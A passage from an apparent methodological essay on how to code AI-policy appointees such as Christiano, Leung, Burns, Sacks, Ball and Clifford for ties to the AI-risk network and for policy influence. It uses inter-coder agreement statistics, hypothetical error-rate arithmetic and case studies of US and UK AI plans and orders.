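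VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not specify whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to resign. The sources may have withheld their employer's name to protect themselves, so the omission does not show that they were outsiders. It is reasonable to believe that some people at NIST objected, but the report is not good enough evidence of a widespread revolt.

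VentureBeat described Christiano as known for his ties to effective altruism but named no job, grant or statement connecting him to it. His ties to AI risk work are much easier to document. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, he founded the Alignment Research Center and launched a project to test companies' most advanced models from outside. The project later moved to the evaluation organisation METR. At OpenAI he did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer.

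Each of these items is also a qualification for designing and running the institute's tests. Few people had already set up an organisation to do such work.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the choice on those grounds. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". The defence is stronger for designing tests than for understanding the weapons themselves. The department's biography of Christiano lists degrees in mathematics and computer science but no work in chemistry, biology or nuclear science, so someone else would have had to supply that knowledge.

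Kaushik said he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive, because the agency was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists. But he wrote that a fast hire was worth celebrating, since the executive order's deadlines required one.

Christiano had also once put the chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity at 50%, which is why SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline. This estimate is better evidence of his views than any job he held, and he gave it before the appointment, when he had no reason to please a minister. However, it does not show which policies he wanted.

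The other appointments Raimondo announced that day give some idea of what the department expected from him. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the Defense Department, was to shape the institute's vision and strategy. Mara Campbell, from another part of the Commerce Department, would coordinate its decisions and operations. On paper, the person with the strongest ties to AI risk work had the technical job, and people from elsewhere had strategy and operations. This division of roles fits expertise supply, though designing tests can also give someone influence.

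### Jade Leung's career before government

Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. According to GovAI's profile of her, *Jade Leung*, the centre was then based at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's future. The profile lists her as an author of papers on regulating the most advanced AI and on testing models for extreme risks. It also lists her as an affiliate and as the Prime Minister's adviser, so GovAI was still claiming a connection to her at least five years after she left its staff.

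Jade Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, as an adviser and governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). An earlier biography, OECD's *Jade Leung*, adds that she was a partner at Apollo Projects and advised start-ups that aimed to improve the long-term future. When Starmer appointed her in 2025, the Tech.eu and Markson headlines identified her by her job at OpenAI. A coder who read only those headlines would have recorded a tie to the AI industry and missed her tie to GovAI.

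Leung also spoke at least twice at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. In the transcript of her 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), she refers to "the way that we want it to go, generally, as an altruistic community". She could be describing herself as part of that community, or just addressing the audience politely.

Leung's talk shows the risk of inferring a speaker's views from the event. Speaking at EA Global did not mean she wanted strict state control of AI. She argued that AI companies were better placed than governments to lead the early stages of AI governance, because governments moved slowly and lacked technical expertise. She thought public opinion and the threat of costly regulation could push companies to behave well. But she said companies would not be enough on their own, because they could not pass laws and outside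 groups were better at checking whether they kept their promises. Five years later she took a government job testing companies' models, bringing some of the expertise she had said governments lacked.

While at GovAI, Leung criticised her own field in a Future of Life Institute podcast. She thought its members engaged with AI companies partly because the people there were familiar and seemed to share their values, and she warned against groupthink. Her close ties to the network do not show that she would defend its opinions.

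### Collin Burns's career before his selection

Burns won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy in April 2021, shortly before he began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* puts the cost of that year's class at about $1 million over five years and the number of fellows at four, though it describes five. The fellowship was a funding tie, and it came with event ties because the foundation also planned one or two gatherings a year to help the fellows form a community.

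The fellows held different views of AI. Burns wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned with human values. Meena Jagadeesan studied incentives and fairness in automated decisions, and Jared Quincy Davis hoped to apply advances in AI to more problems in science and industry.

Burns later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Mitchell reported when the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. A publication database, *Collin Burns*, lists at least 13 of his papers from 2019 to 2026. They include a test of how well models write code, and research on using weak supervision to draw out a stronger model's abilities. He was one of Wen's 12 co-authors in 2025. The papers are good evidence that he could judge an AI evaluation, and those about controlling stronger models are some evidence that he was concerned about such models.

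### A strict and a loose rule

A strict rule might count an appointee as tied only if one of the following was true during the four years before the post began:

- they worked for a non-profit mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI
- they held a grant intended to reduce those risks
- they publicly described themselves as part of the network.

A loose rule might count any of the six kinds of tie at any date, including a job at an AI company.

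| Post | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, 2023 | Tied, if GovAI qualifies | Tied |
| Leung, the Prime Minister's adviser, 2025 | Not tied | Tied |
| Burns, chosen to direct CAISI, 2026 | Not tied by the date of the award, tied by the dates of payment | Tied |

Leung changes category between her two posts because her GovAI job had ended more than four years before the second. Whether GovAI qualifies is debatable. The Future of Life Institute described its aim as helping humanity capture AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks.

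Whether Burns's grant falls within the time limit depends on whether the coder uses the award date or the payment dates. Open Philanthropy made the award five years before his selection, which is outside the limit. But he began his doctorate later in 2021, so even one academic year of support would have run past April 2022, which is within the limit. Payment dates are the better choice, because a funder has more influence over someone it is still paying.

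All three appointments count as tied under the loose rule. Under the strict rule, the number ranges from zero to two, depending on how the coder classifies GovAI's purpose and dates a grant. Neither choice has much to do with what Leung or Burns believed when they took their posts.

### Why skill and ties go together

Open Philanthropy chose Burns's fellowship class from 397 applicants. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and also for applicants who were interested in making AI's long-term effects central to their research. The fellowship is therefore evidence that Burns was an unusually good researcher and that he cared about AI's long-term effects. Nobody can tell from the award alone which of these led the Commerce Department to choose him.

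Expertise and ties to AI risk networks are confounded, meaning that a third factor, years of work on AI testing, can produce both even if neither causes the other. That work teaches people how to test models. It also brings them jobs, grants and co-authors in a field where people concerned about catastrophe did much of the early work and funded a lot of it. A department that hires only for skill will therefore end up with many appointees who have these ties.

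Suppose that 50 people in a country can design tests for dangerous abilities, and that 40 of them have some tie to the AI risk network. A minister who hired ten of the 50 at random would hire, on average, eight people with ties. That is the same proportion as in the pool, though critics might call it a takeover. All ten would have ties about 8% of the time, even with random hiring.

The right comparison is therefore with everyone who could have done the job, though it misses influence the network exerted earlier by paying to train the 40. A tie is also more informative when the post needs no rare skill. Raimondo chose a manager from her own department as the institute's chief operating officer. If she had chosen someone from an AI risk non-profit, the need for technical skill would not have explained the choice.

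### Old ties, company jobs and dropped labels

Ties weaken with time. Borgatti and Halgin cite evidence from the sociologist Ronald Burt that ties between otherwise separate circles are especially likely to decay. When an appointee moves from a non-profit to a ministry, their old colleagues mostly do not know their new ones, so their ties to the non-profit are at risk. By 2026, Leung's 2018 talk was weak evidence of any current connection. Beliefs may last longer than contacts, which is another reason to record them separately.

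People who work at an AI company do not necessarily share a view of AI risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained his decision to help design the character of the company's AI, Claude, and stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Both men took the risks seriously but made opposite decisions about working there, and a colleague who joined for the salary would have the same employer on their record.

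Other people may see a job at a company as a sign of loyalty to it. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. If that is right, officials were probably more worried about a company they were fighting than about his views on AI catastrophe.

People also stop using a label when it puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose 40 of 100 AI policy researchers called themselves effective altruists in early 2022, and half of them stopped after FTX collapsed that November. A count based on self-description would fall from 40 to 20, even if nobody had changed their mind, job or funder. Someone who avoided the label in 2021 probably did not identify with the movement, but avoiding it was weaker evidence of that by 2024. Using the label in 2024 was better evidence of conviction, because people did so despite the disadvantage.

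### How far two coders agree

Two people who apply the same written rule will still disagree about some cases. In a hypothetical study, two coders each mark 30 of 100 appointees as tied, and their codes match for 80 of the 100.

| | Second coder: tied | Second coder: not tied |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: tied | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: not tied | 10 | 60 |

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each coder had assigned their 30 "tied" labels at random, both would have marked an appointee as tied with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both as not tied with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. These add up to 0.58, so they would have agreed on about 58 cases.

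Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.52 moderate. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when ties are rare. If two coders each mark five of 100 appointees as having ties, but never the same one, they agree on 90 cases, yet their kappa is about −0.05.

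The 20 disputed cases are worth reading one by one. Suppose that 12 of them arose because only one coder counted company jobs. If a clearer rule leads both coders to classify six of those as tied and six as not tied, agreement rises to 92 cases and kappa to 0.81. This makes the coding more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If both coders rely on the same newspaper's description of Christiano, they will agree even if the newspaper is wrong.

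### What wrong codes do to a count

Suppose that 10 of 100 appointees have ties that would meet the written definition if all the facts were known. The coder's rule correctly flags eight of them (80%), but also wrongly flags nine of the other 90 (10%). The coder therefore reports 17 tied appointees, of whom nine are errors.

A rule that classifies most people correctly can therefore still flag more untied people than tied ones, because untied people are so much more numerous. Anyone who published the 17 names would mislabel more than half of them.

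A coder who knows the error rates can correct the total, but still can't tell which people were misclassified. If T people are truly tied, the rule flags 0.8T + 0.1 × (100 − T), or 10 + 0.7T. Setting this equal to the 17 people flagged gives T = 10. To estimate the error rates, the coder could investigate a random sample of appointees much more thoroughly, for example by asking them for complete employment and funding histories.

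Coding errors also make real differences look smaller. Suppose 40% of truly tied appointees have influence, compared with 10% of the others. Among the 17 people flagged, the expected number with influence is 8 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 4.1, or about 24%. Among the 83 not flagged, it is 2 × 0.4 + 81 × 0.1 = 8.9, or about 11%. The measured gap is therefore about 13 percentage points, when the true gap is 30.

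### A coding protocol

1. Write down the question, the organisations that count and the time limit before looking at any appointee. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the rule until a famous name falls on the expected side.
2. Use only public sources, and keep a copy of each. Do not infer ties from friendships, partners or housemates.
3. Give each tie its own row, with its type, the organisation, and its start and end dates.
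4. Record beliefs in a separate field, with the exact words, the date, and whether the appointee said them before or after taking the post. Never fill this field in from a tie, or from a label that someone else applied.
5. Record evidence of skill separately too, and estimate how many equally qualified people have no tie.
6. Enter "unknown" when the sources do not settle a question. Enter "no" only after checking a source that would probably have mentioned the tie, such as a full employment history.
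7. Have two people code every case independently, and publish their kappa from before they discussed the disagreements.

For Christiano in April 2024, the entries would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Employment ties | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; former head of a team at OpenAI; end dates to be checked |
| Belief | Once gave a 50% chance of doom from AI, before the appointment |
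| Skill | Training models with human feedback; testing companies' models from outside |
| Calls himself an effective altruist | Unknown |
| Staff opposition | Reported by at least two anonymous sources; not coded as a tie |

The results should then appear side by side under several rules, including one that counts every "unknown" as tied and one that counts none of them as tied. If tied appointees seem more influential only when company jobs count as ties, the finding may be about people from AI companies rather than people who fear a catastrophe.

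## Combining the markers and checking them on other appointees

Two researchers can agree on an appointee's powers, budget, career and outputs but disagree about whether that person had influence, because they combine the facts differently. Adding up scores is the simplest method, but it can rank appointees in the wrong order.

### Adding up scores

Suppose a researcher gives each marker 0, 1 or 2 points. For decision rights, an appointee gets 0 for a right to comment, 1 for a right to propose and 2 for a right to veto or decide. The other three markers (control of money and staff, survival across governments, and traceable outputs) have similar scales, so the highest possible total is 8.

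The ranking depends on weights that nobody knows how to set. With equal weights, an official with only 2 points for decision rights ranks above an adviser with only 1 point for outputs. If outputs count three times as much as decision rights, the adviser ranks higher, by 3 points to 2.

Adding up points also lets one marker make up for the lack of another. An official with a veto, a large budget and long service could score 6 points but have, by definition, no influence, because the runner-up for the job would have done exactly the same things.

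### A rule with two conditions

A better rule applies to one decision at a time. An appointee influenced the decision only if both of these are true:

1. The appointee had a route to the decision. This could be a right to propose or approve it, a conversation with the person who made it, or a document that reached that person in time.
2. The likely replacement would have acted differently, and the decision would have changed as a result.

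If the appointee had no route, or the replacement would have done the same, the coder enters zero. If the appointee had a route but there is no evidence about the replacement, the coder enters "unknown".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 chance that an adviser had a route to a decision and, given that route, a 0.2 chance that a replacement would have changed the outcome. The chance that the adviser had influence is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Averaging the two numbers, which is in effect what adding scores does, gives 0.55 and makes influence look more likely than not.

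Decision rights, money and outputs mostly help to establish the route. Career records can help with the second condition because, when someone leaves, they can be compared with a real successor instead of an imagined one. If the next adviser works for the same minister and drops a testing programme within a month, the programme probably depended on the adviser who left.

This rule will miss some real influence, such as when colleagues never draft a plan because they expect an appointee to fight it. A researcher looking for cases to investigate might therefore start by adding up the markers instead. Anyone making a public claim about a named person should use the stricter rule.

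Neither condition depends on what the appointee thinks about AI, so the rule should also work on David Sacks, Dean Ball and Matt Clifford, whom observers do not usually place in the AI risk network.

### David Sacks in office

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in January 2025. An executive order that month made him one of three officials responsible for developing an AI action plan within 180 days. Under a second order in December, he and the president's science adviser had to recommend a law that would override many state AI rules, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Both orders gave him a right to propose, which is rung 2 on the ladder of decision rights. His budget and staff should be entered as unknown.

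Sacks's time in office is hard to code. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days in any 365-day period, and he kept his job at the investment firm Craft Ventures. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day. The White House counted only the days he worked. He left in March 2026 because his term had run out, according to The Daily Signal. A coder should record about 14 months in the post and an unknown number of days worked.

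The December order is weak evidence of influence. A draft leaked on 20 November and the White House apparently paused it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). On 8 December Trump and Sacks posted that an order was coming, and Trump signed it three days later. But Congress had already tried and failed more than once to stop states from regulating AI, so the idea had other supporters, and a different adviser might have proposed much the same order.

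### The phone call of 21 May 2026

Better evidence comes from after Sacks left the post. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models before their release. By then Sacks was co-chair of the president's science council, an unpaid advisory body.

Sacks phoned the president that morning to object, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already in the air. One official said Sacks had "derailed it".

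The call gave Sacks a way to affect the decision. There is also fairly good evidence that the decision would have been different without him, because the White House is unlikely to have invited the heads of AI companies to a signing it expected to cancel.

But other people objected too. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. A source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor adds that the objectors found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

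Trump's dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because he presumably disliked it just as much when his staff arranged the ceremony. Something changed his mind at the last moment, but it could have been Musk, Zuckerberg or the text of the order.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order that gave the government 30 days to examine a model before release. The draft would have allowed up to 90. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, links the change to warnings from Sacks and industry leaders. But O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, notes that it was not immediately clear how far the two versions differed overall.

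If Sacks wanted no review period, and the limit would have stayed at 90 days without him, his influence was 60 days (90 − 30). If Musk and Zuckerberg would have got the limit down to 30 days without him, his influence was zero.

Observers are more confident of Sacks's influence. Fortune (2026) credited him with a successful lobbying effort, and Basu calls him a powerful outside adviser. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by a group critical of corporate power, describes him as steering Trump's AI policy to the benefit of industry. The evidence supports some influence over the May order, but it doesn't settle whether he had influence while in office, because he was working for a president who already agreed with him about regulation.

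### Dean Ball and the US AI Action Plan

Ball was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from mid-April to August 2025, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Soon after leaving, he described in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* how he wrote most of the plan the White House released that July.

By Ball's account, OSTP had no formal power and controlled no budget. It had about 25 or 30 staff. Ball was not among the three officials whom Trump had made responsible for the plan, but he "held the pen", meaning he kept the master text and decided what to do when agencies asked for conflicting changes.

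Ball also designed the approval process. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, so he ran 20 to 40 small consultations at once. Other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before its release, while the agencies saw it only at the last minute. This process gave him considerable real authority over the wording, although his superiors could overrule him.

The plan contained more than 90 nonbinding recommendations. According to Ball, agencies soon began to cite it to support their own projects. In January 2026, five months after Ball left, the House Science Committee (2026) called the head of OSTP, Michael Kratsios, to a hearing on how to carry it out. A coder who treated a short stay as a sign of little influence would have underrated Ball.

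It is harder to judge what another author would have written. Ball joined only in mid-April, and he said that by late April the draft was already about 75% similar to the final version. He also said he had done most of his research before entering the White House. If the April draft came from that research, another author would probably have produced a different plan. If colleagues had written much of it before he arrived, the plan might have looked similar without him.

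Much of the work was expertise supply, because Trump had already set the goal, which Ball summed up as American dominance in AI. Ball still had some choice over the contents. For example, he wanted a section on farming but left it out because he had too few proposals he was sure about.

Observers agree that Ball mattered, but they credit others too. MeriTalk gives him a large role, and Statecraft calls him the organising author. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credits Krishnan with shaping the same plan. The evidence supports the claim that Ball shaped the text, but it gives less reason for confidence that he changed what the government did.

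One of Ball's later ideas may also have reached the White House. Frazier and Rozenshtein compare the reviews in the May 2026 draft to a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Ball had proposed. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, and Frazier has an interest in noticing it because the proposal was partly his.

In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). A coder should date his tie to OpenAI from 2026, so that it does not affect the coding of what he wrote in 2025.

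### Matt Clifford and the British plan

In July 2024 the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Kyle told MPs in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Kyle wanted ways to build a competitive AI industry and spread the use of AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Clifford was therefore working towards a goal that a minister had set.

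Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* made 50 recommendations, which ministers were free to reject. He did not control the money either. The government left funding details to later announcements, including the Spending Review, according to techUK's *The UK's AI moment*.

Clifford stayed on as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI Opportunities, according to the law firm BCLP (2025). He left for personal reasons at the end of July 2025, as Markson reported, about a year after Kyle commissioned the plan.

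The plan is unusually easy to trace because the government published its response on the same day, 13 January 2025. Even so, counts of the accepted recommendations differ. The law firm Wiggin found that the government had agreed to 47 and had partly accepted the other three or was already consulting on them. Another law firm, Burges Salmon, counted 48, and The Independent reported that the government had accepted all 50.

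Which count is correct hardly matters for judging influence. An acceptance rate of 94% or 100% shows that the government followed Clifford's advice, but not what it would have done without him. A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* also noted that not everything was new.

A specific recommendation would be a better test. The government accepted Clifford's proposal to expand publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, as SCL reported. Clifford probably influenced the target if officials had been planning a fivefold expansion before July 2024 and nobody else had suggested twentyfold, but probably did not if an earlier departmental draft contained that figure.

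The markers and the observers' accounts both indicate that the government adopted the plan. Clifford's influence remains unknown because the observers mostly described what ministers had accepted, not what another author would have proposed.

### Where the two rules disagree

Clifford scores 3 on the points scale, with 1 for his right to propose, 2 for a plan that the government followed and 0 for money. The survival marker does not apply, because he took up and left his post under the same government.

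Sacks scores 0 in total for the events of 21 May 2026. He gets nothing for decision rights because his council could only advise, nothing for money, and nothing for outputs because he objected by phone and left no document to trace. The survival marker cannot be used here either, because Trump was still president.

The two-condition rule reverses the order. Sacks had a route to the decision, and reasonable evidence suggests it would have gone differently without him. Clifford also had a route, but we lack evidence about what a replacement would have done.

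The sum gives the wrong result because Sacks held no powerful office, although that morning he needed only a president who would take his call. Adding access as a fifth marker would not fix this, because Sacks and Clifford would each gain 2 points and Clifford would still lead by 5 to 2.

### Ten cases compared

The table scores each appointee on one decision or period. A score of 0 means little or none, 1 means some and 2 means a lot. The word after each score shows the level of confidence in it. A question mark means the evidence is too thin for a score.

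| Appointee and case | Access | Expertise supply | Influence | Fact that would change the influence entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, order of May 2026 | 2, high | 0, medium | 1, medium | Trump had decided to cancel before Sacks called |
| Ball, US AI Action Plan | 2, medium | 2, high | 1, low | A draft from before mid-April 2025 with the same recommendations |
| Clifford, British plan | 2, high | 2, medium | ? | Officials' own plans from before July 2024 |
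| Christiano, tests at the US institute | ? | 2, high | ? | A test he added that nobody had asked for |
| Hogarth, British taskforce | 2, high | 1, low | ? | The spending plan from before June 2023 |
| De Zoete, adviser to Sunak | 2, high | 1, low | ? | A record of who first proposed the institute |
| Leung, adviser to Starmer | 2, medium | 2, medium | ? | Dated advice that changed a decision |
| De Zoete and Burnikell, letter of November 2026 | 2, high | 1, medium | ? | A draft that identifies who proposed the four principles |
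| Burns, chosen to direct CAISI | 0, medium | 0, high | 0, high | A decision that he signed in his few days there |
| Fall, director of CAISI | ? | 1, low | ? | Test plans from before and after he arrived |

Seven of the ten influence entries are unknown, compared with two of the ten access entries. Reporting lines and quoted letters are often public, but shortlists and early drafts rarely are.

Only Sacks and Ball have a positive score for influence, and neither is usually counted as part of the AI risk network. This is poor evidence that people outside the network have more influence, because the appointees' work is unevenly documented. Journalists had inside sources on Sacks's call, and Ball described his own methods at length, but the evidence about Christiano's work is mostly an official list of his duties.

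### Selection of visible cases

Sacks, Ball and Clifford can be studied because journalists and lawyers wrote about them, which makes them unusual. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 200 advisers have influence, and that the press covers ten of those 20 and 18 of the other 180. Ten of the 28 advisers covered, or about 36%, would then have influence, compared with 10% of all advisers.

Press coverage also favours dramatic events. A cancelled ceremony makes news, but an adviser who quietly removes a paragraph from a draft does not.

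Appointees who attract press coverage can still be used to test a method. Adding up the scores gave Sacks no points for a day on which he probably had influence, and that is a fault in the method regardless of why he was noticed. But to estimate what share of all appointees have influence, a researcher would need to pick posts at random from a full staff list before reading any coverage. Most of the answers would probably be "unknown" at first, so the researcher would also need interviews and internal records.

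### Observers as a yardstick

Informed observers often rely on the same few reports, and some have a stake in the answer. The Revolving Door Project campaigns against people like Sacks. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listened to a variety of experts, but a spokesman would be expected to say that. Checking the table's scores against observers' opinions is also circular, because both are based on the anonymous accounts of Sacks's call.

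Agreement with observers is therefore weak support for a method, and it is less useful than disagreement, which can lead a researcher to a missing fact. A researcher who gave Sacks a total of 0 and then read that he was powerful would have reason to look for a route that the markers did not cover.

Predictions offer a more independent check. Gold (2026) saw little reason, in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, to expect a new adviser to change the narrative on AI safety. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Trump named Clayton to the job in October. If Sacks's influence depends on his access to Trump, it should continue while Clayton holds the title. If Clayton wins a longer review period over Sacks's objections, the case that Sacks still has influence will be weaker.

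### False precision

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 only rank cases. The step from 0 to 1 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2, which is another reason not to add the scores. Words such as "none", "some" and "a lot" would be just as uncertain, and numbers make it easier to see where two coders disagree.

A researcher can limit the harm from low-confidence scores by checking whether a conclusion still holds when they all move by one step. If Ball's influence score falls from 1 to 0, it is no longer true that two of the ten appointees had influence. The finding that most influence entries are unknown would still hold, because it does not depend on Ball's score.
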